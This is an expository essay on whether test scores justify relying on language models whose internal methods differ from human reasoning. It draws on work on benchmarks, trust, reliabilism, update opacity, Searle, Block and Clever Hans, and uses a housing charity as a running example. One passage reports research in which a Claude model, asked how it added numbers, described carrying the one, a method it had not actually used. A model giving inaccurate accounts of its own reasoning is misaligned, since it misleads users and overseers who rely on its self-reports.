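# Test scores as grounds for trusting language models that do not think like people

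## What a test score is asked to show

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts the next word well across an enormous body of human writing. Further training rewards the model for helpful answers and, in recent models, for working through a problem step by step before answering. Nobody writes the rules it follows. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that models learn their own strategies and that their developers do not understand how the models do most of what they do.

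People usually test what a language model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading, which researchers use to compare models. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency. In the late 1980s, after years of disappointed expectations, DARPA began to judge projects by their results on shared problems with held-back test data. In MNIST, a well-known benchmark, models have to identify handwritten digits in small grey images, and current methods get about 99.87% right.

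A score is an average. For a model *f* and *n* test items, each with an input *x* and a correct answer *y*, the error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is the grading rule, which in the simplest case gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A model that gets 450 of 500 multiple-choice questions right has an error of 0.1, or a score of 90%. That figure is a fact about 500 answers. It becomes interesting only when someone takes it as evidence of something else.

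### The same answer by another route

Many of the tests that language models now pass were written for people. An examiner who passes a person relies on background knowledge about people, such as roughly how much they can memorize, what sort of mistakes they make, and which abilities tend to occur together. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, make this point about the methods of experimental psychology and add that there is no reason in advance to think the same assumptions hold for language models.

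The worry is about mechanism, the internal process by which a person or a model arrives at an answer. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) illustrate it in their textbook, *Agentic Large Language Models*, with a classic test of whether a child can keep track of what someone else believes. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard, and while he is away somebody moves it to the green one. The child has to say where Maxi will look for it. Children learn to answer this between the ages of about three and seven, helped by pretend play, shared attention and talk about what other people want and think. Language models learn to answer it almost entirely from text, and need several orders of magnitude more language than children do. A model's correct answer may come from tracking Maxi's belief, but it may equally come from a copy of the test in the training data or a surface cue in the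 wording. Van Duijn and colleagues also report work by Nikankin and others (2025), who looked inside models doing arithmetic and found a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each cover a narrow numerical pattern, rather than a single procedure.

A test score is evidence only about behaviour. Researchers can also look in a model's internal activity for the relevant information, such as where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, and then alter that information to see whether the answer changes. Van Duijn and colleagues consider evidence from such interventions the strongest, but it is scarce, partly because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which restricts most of the research to small models and narrow tasks. They also point out that psychologists have not settled how people solve the Maxi problem either, which tends to be overlooked in talk of "unlike human thought".

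### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists use the terms "performance" and "competence" to distinguish a result from the ability behind it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced them in 1965 for grammar. As *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains his usage, competence is a speaker's idealized knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance is how the speaker uses that knowledge in actual speech. Millière and Rathkopf reword the distinction so that it does not presuppose a mind that knows things. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

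A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence by panicking. A model that adds by looking up sums in a giant memorized table is like the cheating student, because it gets every sum in the table right but cannot do any others. Millière and Rathkopf would deny that this model is competent, but they would grant competence to a model that had found a general method of adding, however strange that method looked to a person.

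Cases where a test understates a model's ability, as an exam can for a student who panics, are less familiar. Hu and Frank (2024) tested whether models distinguish "every child has studied" from "every child have studied". Models often did worse when asked about the sentences in words than when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each one, because answering the question added a demand unrelated to grammar. Lampinen (2023) found that models given a few worked examples did as well as people, or better, at long sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. Researchers had earlier reported that people did better, but those people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Muennighoff and others (2025) found that a model's results on hard mathematics and science questions improved when they let it write a longer chain of reasoning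 before answering. A model's failure when it has little room to reason is therefore weak evidence of what it cannot do.

Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers use the distinction between competence and performance to discount models' successes but hardly ever to excuse their failures. That seems fair as a criticism of science, but it matters less to somebody deciding whether to use a model. The user needs the model to work under the time limit and wording the job imposes, and a competence that only appears under other conditions doesn't help with that.

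### Four inferences from one score

Suppose a model scores 90% on 500 multiple-choice questions about tenancy law. A housing charity could draw at least four conclusions from that score.

- The model would also get about 90% of further questions from the same setters. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this generalization. It rests on the hold-out principle, that a score on a random sample of unseen tasks estimates the score on others from the same source.
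- The model would do well at other tasks, such as reading a tenant's rambling email alongside a scanned lease and noticing that a deadline passed last week. Their word for this step is extrapolation.
- The model understands tenancy law. Freiesleben and Zezulka speak of conceptualization when someone moves from benchmark results to the broad task behind them. A claim of understanding goes further, because it also concerns how the model gets its answers. It raises the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test supports claims about the ability it is said to measure.
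- The charity should let the model draft replies to tenants. This is a decision, and it depends on much that no exam measures: who checks the drafts, what a mistake costs the tenant, what happens to tenants now when the phone line is busy.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, notes that a typical argument from a benchmark to professional use passes through four things: the model's answers on the test, the output of a product built around the model, that output after a human has reviewed it, and the consequences of acting on it. The score records only the first. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, find that evaluation across the field also concentrates on the model, and may miss ways an assistant falls short once it is used among people and institutions.

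We don't usually separate these conclusions for human candidates, because understanding connects them. We take the law graduate's pass as a sign that she understands the subject, and we expect someone who understands it to cope with an odd lease that no examiner thought of. Most of the dispute over language models is about what a score supports when that connection is in doubt. Those who defend scores hold that the charity can base a decision on results without settling whether the model understands anything, provided it behaves dependably on the work in question. Their critics reply that understanding was what justified the step to untested tasks, so without it the charity learns little from a score beyond how the model handles multiple-choice questions. A third group thinks the charity should treat each conclusion as a separate claim with its own evidence. Hardly anyone denies that a properly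 run test gives some evidence of how a model will do on further questions of the same kind.

### Trust and reliance

Whether to use a model is partly a question of trust. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2021) starts from a definition of trust between people, in which A trusts B if A believes that B will act in A's best interest and accepts being vulnerable to what B does. The paper applies these two conditions to machines.

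One condition for trust is risk. A loan officer who uses an automated credit score stands to lose if the applicant defaults. She trusts the score only if she recognizes that it could be wrong and relies on it anyway. Jacovi and colleagues dismiss experiments that simply ask volunteers whether they trust a model on a trivial task, because there is no trust when nothing is at stake.

The other condition is a contract, an explicit statement of what the person trusts the model to do. In their example, a program sorts cases into two groups and is right half the time, no better than a coin. A user who knows that its errors fall mostly in one recognizable type of case can still trust it on the others. On this analysis, what people loosely call trusting a model to be correct is being able to tell where it will be correct. Contracts also depend on context, since a model may do well on medical samples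 that resemble its training data and badly on those with rare features. "States the notice period correctly when the tenant supplies the lease" is specific enough to be a contract, while "good at tenancy law" is too vague.

Jacovi and colleagues use the word "reliance" only for things that nobody thinks have intentions, such as a stool one expects to hold one's weight. In arguments about test scores, the word usually means acting on a system's output without fully checking it. A person can rely on a model in this sense whether or not they feel warmly towards it.

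Trust is an attitude of the user, while trustworthiness is a property of the model, its capacity to keep the contract. Either can exist without the other. Trust is warranted when trustworthiness causes it, and Jacovi and colleagues give a practical test for this. An evaluator measures how much people trust the model, secretly makes the model worse or better, and measures again. If their trust does not change, something else was producing it, typically a polished screen design. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good screens, so the screen may be a passable guide to quality, but it would look just as good with a broken model behind it. Too much trust relative to trustworthiness leads people to misuse a system, and too little leads them to leave a useful one unused.

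Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. Intrinsic trust comes from the system's observable reasoning, when a user understands how it actually reaches its answers and finds that this matches good reasoning on the subject. A patient might trust a doctor in this way because she cites respectable studies for her advice. Extrinsic trust comes from evaluating behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor because she has a long record of correct diagnoses or graduated from a school known for rigorous examinations. If a model's mechanism is opaque or alien, intrinsic trust is hard to establish, so trust has to rest mostly on test scores.

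A reassuring account of how a tool works is not necessarily a safer reason to trust it than a test score. Sellers of legal-research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented content), for the sensible-sounding reason that the tools looked up answers in authoritative databases. Reynolds reports that when Magesh and others (2025) tested the products, those of LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

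Extrinsic trust also has a weakness. Jacovi and colleagues observe that it is trust in the evaluation scheme, so the scheme must be trustworthy as well as the model. Ideally, only a model capable of keeping the contract could pass, just as the doctor's diploma reassures her patients only because the school fails people who would make bad doctors. For a set of test questions, this means that the answer key must be right, the questions must resemble the ones users ask and continue to do so, and the grading rule must measure what the contract specifies.

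### A pass as evidence

This last requirement can be put in numbers. A trust signal is evidence, short of proof, that should change how far one relies on a system. Imagine that the housing charity has 100 candidate models, and that half of them would be reliable at the job it has in mind. Reliable models pass a certain test 90% of the time and unreliable ones 30% of the time. So 45 reliable models pass, along with 15 unreliable ones, and of the 60 that pass, 45 are reliable. A pass has raised the probability of reliability from 50% to 75%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem:

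$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{reliable})\,P(\text{reliable})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{reliable})\,P(\text{reliable}) + P(\text{pass}\mid\text{unreliable})\,P(\text{unreliable})}$$

If unreliable models instead pass 80% of the time, the same 45 reliable models pass, but so do 40 unreliable ones. A pass then raises the probability that a model is reliable only from 50% to 45 in 85, or about 53%. The charity learns almost nothing from it. It would learn rather more from a fail, because only 5 of the 15 models that fail are reliable, which lowers the probability to a third.

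The proportion of candidates that are reliable also matters. If only one in ten is reliable, passing the better of the two tests (the one that unreliable models pass 30% of the time) raises the probability that a model is reliable only from 10% to 25%. If half are reliable, passing two such tests raises it to 90%, but only if an unreliable model that passes one test is no more likely than other unreliable models to pass the second. An unreliable model that passed by recognizing the questions will pass again if the second test draws on the same material. Reynolds warns more generally that three tests built from the same sources do not provide three independent routes to a conclusion.

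The calculation has no term for how a model thinks. A test is a good signal if reliable and unreliable models get different results on it, and a model that works nothing like a person could be either reliable or unreliable. This helps the defenders of scores. But the calculation needs an estimate of how often unreliable models pass, and that depends on how they reach their answers. Examiners know roughly how often an incompetent person passes, because they know the ways people scrape through, and few candidates can memorize every past paper. A language model may reach right answers by methods that no human candidate could use and that would not work on the job itself. Sceptics argue that unreliable models often pass tests written for people.

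## The case for relying on scores when the mechanism is unlike ours

Defenders of scores reply that an examiner has to know how weak candidates pass only because an exam is a stand-in for the job. If the charity tests a model on the job itself, or on a random sample of it, nobody has to guess how the model reached a right answer. Similarly, a pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters how they will vote can estimate the result without knowing why people vote as they do.

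### What a random sample guarantees

Suppose the housing charity takes all the questions that tenants sent it last year, draws 500 of them at random and asks a solicitor to grade a model's answers. The model has never seen these questions, and it gets 475 of them right. By the hold-out principle, the charity can expect about 95% on the rest of the pile. Statisticians can also put a figure on "about":

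$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}} = 0.95 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{500}} \approx 0.95 \pm 0.019$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the score and *n* is the number of questions. The interval runs from about 93.1% to 96.9%. If the charity repeated the exercise with many new samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the model's true rate.

The formula would be the same for a trainee solicitor, because it doesn't depend on how the answers are produced. It assumes that the draw was random, that the solicitor graded the answers correctly and that next year's tenants will ask the same sort of thing. An exam set by law professors doesn't meet the last assumption, since tenants don't write like law professors, so the guarantee covers only further exam questions. A careful defender of scores would therefore put much more weight on a test that the charity builds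 from the letters it receives than on a published benchmark.

### How high a score has to be

Whether 95% is good enough depends on the stakes. Say that a right answer gains the charity *b*, that a wrong one costs it *c*, and that leaving a question unanswered neither gains nor costs anything. If the model is right with probability *p*, relying on it brings in *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* per question on average. That is more than zero when

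$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 9*b*), the threshold is 90%. The whole interval is above that, so the score is enough to justify handing over the questions. At 95% accuracy, the charity gains half of *b* per question on average.

Suppose a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right answer does good, perhaps because a tenant who misses a deadline can lose the flat. The threshold is then 95%, which is exactly what the model scored. The charity would gain 0.38*b* per question if the true rate were at the top of the interval and lose as much if it were at the bottom, so this score isn't enough to decide whether to use the model. A larger test might be enough. For example, a model that got 96% on about 1,500 questions would have an interval that lies just above the threshold. If the harm is 99 times the good, the threshold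 rises to 99%, and a score of 95% becomes strong evidence against using the model without checking its answers.

Not answering usually carries some risk too, because a tenant who gets no reply may act on a neighbour's advice. If the charity is going to answer, and the alternative to the model is a volunteer who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes do the same damage, the model is the better choice at any ratio of harm to good.

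### Believing what nobody can check

A philosopher could still ask whether the charity's adviser is justified in believing a particular answer when nobody can follow how the model reached it. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes up that question for computer simulations, such as those that scientists use to forecast an epidemic. A programmer who knows the hardware can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but a large simulation runs through too many steps for anyone to inspect them all. Philosophers call such a process epistemically opaque. If justification required inspecting every step, scientists would not be justified in believing their simulations.

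Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. On their account, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it tends to produce a high proportion of true results. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who applied it to beliefs in general and illustrated it with an espresso machine. While a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, a good cup from a reliable one makes it more likely that tomorrow's cup will be good, and the drinker doesn't have to know how the machine works.

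The theory in its original form is very permissive, because it allows someone to be justified by using a method that is in fact reliable, even if she could give no reason for thinking so. Durán and Formanek accept this for the person who uses a result but ask more of anyone who vouches for the method. A simulation that depends on random numbers is worthless if its random number generator is faulty, so the methods that people cite as evidence of reliability must be reliable too. Jacovi and colleagues put a similar condition on extrinsic trust. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain of checks ends.

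Durán and Formanek suggest four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against mathematics and measurement, agreement between differently built models, the track record of the technique, and the judgement of experts. Ajelli and colleagues, for instance, simulated an influenza-like epidemic in Italy with two quite different models. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although in one of them 5% to 10% more of the population was infected. Durán and Formanek take this agreement as a reason to believe the predicted timing. Agreement between language models would usually be weaker evidence, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

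In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". All three are external to the algorithm, meaning a person can appeal to them without tracing how an input became an output.

| Type of indicator | What it covers | What it could mean for the charity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, error rates, benchmarking, handling of data, tolerance of unfamiliar inputs | The score of 95%, and how the model copes with badly spelled emails |
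| Scientific practice | Sound concepts and expert knowledge of the field | Whether housing lawyers decided what counts as a right answer |
| Social scrutiny | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by the people concerned | Whether outside lawyers can test the model and dispute its answers |

A test score belongs in the top row. Durán also holds that reliability is more than a track record and depends on what a process would usually do over a suitable range of cases. The 475 right answers are therefore evidence that the model is reliable, but they aren't what makes it reliable.

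Durán considers good technical performance necessary for justification but not sufficient. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into criminal and non-criminal. It scored 0.954 on a measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. (Durán describes this as being right about 95% of the time, which is not quite what the measure means.) Wu and Zhang then assigned the labels at random and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result did not come from fitting noise. Durán still argues that the network's output gave them no justification for believing that someone was a criminal. What counts as crime depends on law and social circumstances, and Wu and Zhang did not base their two categories on any theory or evidence about either.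 Testing on more photographs from the same collection would not have exposed the problem, because any fault in how they chose and labelled the pictures would affect the test set too.

The most developed philosophical defence of opaque systems supports relying on a score together with other evidence, which needn't include an account of the mechanism. Durán's treatment of scientific practice doesn't quite fit even that claim. He praises BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19, partly because its designers built in what biologists know about genes, diseases and drugs, which is a fact about its mechanism. Nobody builds the law of tenancy into a language model this way, so the closer comparison is with an imaginary version of BenevolentAI that finds patterns in data and has no biology built in. Durán would not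 take that system's suggestions at face value, but he allows that researchers could be justified in believing them after clinical trials and scrutiny by other experts.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine is the usual precedent for accepting a result before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades, and how it does so is still uncertain. In both cases doctors relied on what happened to the people who took the drug.

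Doctors have harmed many patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the disease less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Doctors were similarly confident in high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants for women with end-stage breast cancer. Researchers hoped that large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped their trial early because participants taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying at a higher rate. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

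Defenders of opaque systems argue that where knowledge of causes is patchy, as it is in much of medicine, a careful test of whether something works deserves more weight than an account of how it works. An engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand, by contrast, is worth a lot because engineers understand loads and materials almost completely. A hospital that chooses a less accurate program because its staff can follow the reasoning will miss more diagnoses. The staff's own reasoning can be opaque too. A doctor whose patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials adjusts the treatment from experience, and she often can't explain how.

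This is a good argument against demanding an explanation in every case. It is a weaker argument for accepting exam results, because the aspirin precedent concerns effects on patients. The charity could get equivalent evidence by having the model draft letters for a randomly chosen group of tenants and comparing evictions in that group with evictions among the rest. A score of 95% is more like a promising laboratory result. The precedent also doesn't establish how much a system should do unsupervised. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides of the medical debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black-box algorithms but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

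### Other ways to add

Some people would accept this reasoning for pills but still feel that a strange method counts against a language model. Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism when someone makes this a rule and treats any substantial difference between a model's strategy and a person's as evidence that the model's solution lacks generality, even where the model does at least as well as the average person.

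The problem with Millière and Rathkopf's memorized table of sums is that it is narrow, not that it is strange. Suppose the table holds all 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers. On 500 of these sums drawn at random, the table and a general method of adding would both score 100%, but the table would fail completely on four-digit numbers. A defender of scores can be more lenient about the table than Millière and Rathkopf are, because a shopkeeper who only adds three-digit numbers can rely on either method.

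People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with them. But they want human abilities to guide what researchers look for, not to set conditions that a model must meet. If the definition of an ability included the biological machinery that carries it out, no computer could have the ability, and no experiment could bear on the question.

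Some methods that look odd to us are general. Nanda and colleagues (2022), whose work Millière and Rathkopf discuss, trained a small network on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour dial. The network learned to represent numbers as positions on a circle and add them by rotation, a method that works for sums outside its training data. Earlier in training it had memorized answers, which interfered with the general method for a time, so the network did badly on new sums until further training removed them. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that a fully trained network can contain several methods at once. A cruder method may then spoil the results of a better one.

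In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models did addition. Given 36 + 59, the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, the other computed that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Because the model had not used that method, a record of its right and wrong sums would have been a better guide than its explanation to whether to trust its addition.

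The two-path method differs from both a plain table of sums and the method children learn at school. Experiments are needed to show how far it extends, and the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and others found in models doing arithmetic suggests that some such methods work on some inputs but not others. Millière and Rathkopf are right that strangeness alone proves nothing, but a user who wants to go beyond the tested range still needs to find out whether the model's method is general, either by looking inside the model or by testing it on a wider range of problems.

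### Reliable at what?

Anyone who calls a process reliable has to say which process they mean. Hatherley (2025) observes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that one can compare a doctor with a diagnostic program across the whole population, in one community, within a protected group or among patients with a particular disease. Which does better may depend on the comparison, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the others. Epistemologists call this the generality problem and have long raised it against Goldman.

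This could happen with the charity's 500 questions. Suppose 400 were ordinary and 100 unusual, and the model got 396 of the ordinary ones and 79 of the unusual ones right, for a total of 475, the same 95% as before. Suppose also that an experienced human adviser gets 94% of ordinary questions and 90% of unusual ones right.

| | Ordinary questions | Unusual questions | Overall, if a fifth are unusual | Overall, if half are unusual |
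|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 99% | 79% | 95% | 89% |
| Human adviser | 94% | 90% | 93.2% | 92% |

The model does better overall on last year's mix of questions but worse on the unusual ones. If a change in the law made unusual questions more common, the same model would do worse overall.

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, the most recent statement of the reliabilist position, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) answer this objection by defining justification relative to a task. A person is justified in accepting a system's output for a stated task if the system is reliable for that task across the kinds of case in which people use it. The charity could let the model answer ordinary questions and pass unusual ones to the adviser, provided it can tell them apart. The charity would then be right 97.2% of the time, a higher rate than either the model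 or the adviser could reach alone.

Dividing a test into narrower tasks, however, leaves less evidence about each one. A score of 79 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 87%. If only five of the 100 questions concerned houseboats, the charity has learned almost nothing about how well the model answers questions about them. Some knowledge of the mechanism would help in deciding how finely to divide the test, because it could show which differences between questions affect the model's answers.

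Whether a good score justifies trust can also depend on exactly how the task is stated. Durán discusses a neural network, described by Caruana and colleagues (2015), that predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to come to serious harm. It rated asthmatics as low-risk, which was statistically correct because hospitals gave them more intensive care and they did well as a result. The network reliably predicted patients' outcomes under the usual care, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have withdrawn the care that made the low-risk ratings correct.

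The process usually includes people as well. Ferrario and colleagues apply the theory to a human and a system working together, because the patient or tenant receives their joint output. They cite Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's (2024) meta-analysis of more than 100 studies, in which such teams often beat people working alone but did not, on average, beat whichever of the human or the system did better alone. The charity therefore can't assume that an adviser using a model that scores 95% will be right at least 95% of the time, because she may overrule the model when it is correct. A reliabilist would test the adviser and the model together, which takes more work than testing the model alone but still doesn't require examining the model's inner workings.

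### After an update

Developers replace their models every few months. Hatherley explains that updates are necessary because conditions change after a system is trained, as when a hospital's new software records the same facts in a different format. But retraining can have large and unpredictable effects. Even changing the order of the training data can produce a noticeably different model. A doctor might enter the same findings for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receive two different diagnoses. Hatherley calls this "update opacity" when even experts cannot say why the two versions disagree.

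Hatherley argues that testing the new version before release isn't enough. People who work with a system learn when to believe it, and an update can make what they have learned wrong. Suppose the charity's model gets 480 of the 500 questions right (96%) after an update, up from 475. The new version might have corrected 20 of the old one's 25 mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. Three quarters of its mistakes would then be on questions that the old version got right, where the advisers had stopped checking the answers. Bansal and colleagues (2019) found that updates can sharply reduce the accuracy of people and systems working together until the people adjust.

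Human experts also change their minds without notice. Hatherley replies that we can ask them why, that learning a little more seldom changes their judgement much, and that a single expert affects far fewer cases than a widely used system.

A reliabilist can accept nearly all of this. A new version is a new process, and the old score no longer describes it. Ferrario and colleagues count managing updates as one indicator of reliability, which includes tracking versions, telling users what has changed and making sure their expectations still fit. One remedy Hatherley considers, the compatibility score, is itself a kind of test score. It is the proportion of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right, which in the charity's case is 460 out of 475, or about 97%. The charity can calculate it without knowing how either version works. The usual methods of explaining a model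 help less here, because they describe the current version only approximately and don't show how it differs from the last. The objection is therefore a good reason to distrust old scores and to publish more than one number with each new version, but a weak one for preferring explanations.

### Reliance without trust

An adviser may want more than reliability from a source she trusts. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) argues that a reliable model may still fail to give its user knowledge, and compares its outputs with beliefs that rest on statistics alone. Someone with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be almost certain that she will lose, but many philosophers would deny that she knows it before the draw. The paper turns to a safety condition on knowledge, which usually requires that the belief could not easily have been false. A model might have an excellent average score and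 still be unsafe in this sense if it gives the right notice period but would have given a wrong one had the tenant happened to mention her cat.

A defender of scores could answer that tenants need correct advice, not knowledge in the philosopher's sense. That is not quite enough, since nobody would want to depend on a model that makes mistakes when a question includes an irrelevant remark about cats. But the charity can test for this weakness without examining how the model works, by asking each question several times with irrelevant details added and checking whether the answer changes.

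Whether reliability amounts to trust depends partly on the definition of trust. Under Jacovi and colleagues' definition, trust can come from tested behaviour, so a good enough test can warrant it. People who think trust involves expecting goodwill will say that a model, like a ladder, can only be relied on. Durán used "trust" in the title of the 2018 paper, but he, Ferrario and their colleagues now describe trust in AI as contested and write about reliance instead. They call reliance appropriate if you follow the system when it is right and you are wrong, and ignore it when it is wrong and you are right.

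A single score gives little help with that, and the difficulty is greatest when an expert and a system disagree. Hatherley notes that computational reliabilism appears to offer a simple rule, which is to defer to whichever is more reliable, but that in practice people seldom know which one that is. Even when they do know, the rule can mislead. Suppose the question is whether an eviction notice is valid, yes or no. The model is right 95% of the time on such questions and the adviser 93%, and their mistakes are independent. When they agree, they are right 99.6% of the time. When they disagree, the model is right in only 59% of cases:

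$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.07}{0.95 \times 0.07 + 0.05 \times 0.93} \approx 0.59$$

A wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, so the charity requires 90%, and 59% is far below that. The adviser shouldn't send either answer until she has reread the notice and looked up the law, and she can do both without knowing how the model produced its answer.

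## The case that passing a test says little about understanding

Rereading the notice helps the adviser because she understands what she reads. Critics of test scores doubt that a language model understands what it reads, even when it gives the answer she would have given. Some are philosophers, who hold that correct answers alone can never establish understanding. Others are experimenters who have found systems reaching right answers by tricks, or who have given people and models the same task and compared their mistakes and their reasons. Only some of these arguments give the housing charity a reason to expect wrong answers, though writers often fail to distinguish them.

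### A room, a table and an octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him slips of paper with Chinese writing on them. Searle knows no Chinese, but he follows the rulebook to choose which symbols to send back, and his replies are as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese, even though he is doing all that a computer does when it runs a program, which is to handle symbols according to their shape. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

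The usual reply to Searle is that he plays the part of the computer's processor, and nobody claims that the processor understands Chinese. If anything does, it is the whole system of man, rulebook and notes. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know a word of Chinese. His opponents don't think this settles the matter, because whatever carries out a process can lack the understanding that the process produces. For example, the adviser's neurons carry out her reading of a lease, though none of them understands leases.

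Philosophers still disagree about who is right, but the charity can leave the question open. Searle's conclusion is only about understanding. He stipulated that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so a tenant who wrote to it in Chinese could rely on them.

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that can hold any typed conversation of up to an hour. Its programmers have written out every sensible conversation of that length. After each remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line of it. The machine would pass for a person, but Block said it had the intelligence of a toaster, since all the intelligence in its replies came from the programmers. Whether behaviour is intelligent must therefore depend partly on how the system produces it.

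Nobody could build this machine. If each word of a 1,000-word conversation could sensibly be any of ten, there would be 10<sup>1000</sup> conversations to store, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. So any real system that converses freely must work out its replies somehow. Block could accept this, because his argument only needs the machine to be conceivable. The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the same point in 2026, in the comments below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, and added that language models prove an unintelligent system needn't be so large. But this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

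A table for an exam is much easier to build, since 500 questions need only 500 entries. A model whose training data included the questions and their answers could come close to being Block's machine for that exam. Here the argument does bear on reliability, because a table can't answer a question it doesn't contain.

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a link between words and something outside language that a speaker wants to convey. A model trained only on text sees the words but not what they are linked to. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but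 when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

One objection is that text contains a lot of information about the world its writers live in. An octopus that had read millions of messages about bears and sticks could predict the next message better if it kept track of how bears and sticks behave. Developers now also train many models on images, people's ratings of the models' answers, and the results of running the models' code, which an argument about text alone doesn't cover.

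Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller predicted that a system's lack of meaning will eventually show in its behaviour. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, which counts against the simplest form of the prediction, but people have written a lot about bears. If the prediction holds anywhere, it should hold for situations that hardly anyone writes about, such as a custom about repairs on one housing estate. The charity most needs help with letters about such situations.

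### Clever Hans and his successors

In about 1904, crowds in Berlin gathered to watch a horse called Hans do arithmetic. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked for a sum and Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. Hans could answer strangers too, and a commission of experts found no sign of trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of his sight. People who knew the answer unknowingly tensed slightly while Hans tapped and relaxed when he reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them move. Pfungst later took the horse's place and found that he could "answer" in the same way.

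Hans would have scored very well on a random sample of his own performances, and the score would have predicted his next performance. But he couldn't have given the total of a bill unless someone present already knew it. Longer testing under the same conditions would only have made people more confident in him.

Machine learning researchers call the equivalent problem "shortcut learning". In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a system that identified photographs of malignant skin cancers. It relied partly on whether the photograph included a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths were less likely to include one. A clinic that photographed every mole beside a ruler could not have depended on that system, however high its test score.

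Language tests can contain subtle cues that let a model answer correctly without understanding. Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 as a test of common sense that would be harder to fake than conversation. In one pair of sentences, a tree has crashed through the roof of the writer's house, and the writer has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. The system must say whether "it" is the tree or the roof. People answer easily because they know that fallen trees get removed and damaged roofs get repaired. But Ananya explains in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* (2024) that text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model could choose the more common pairing without considering what happened to the house.

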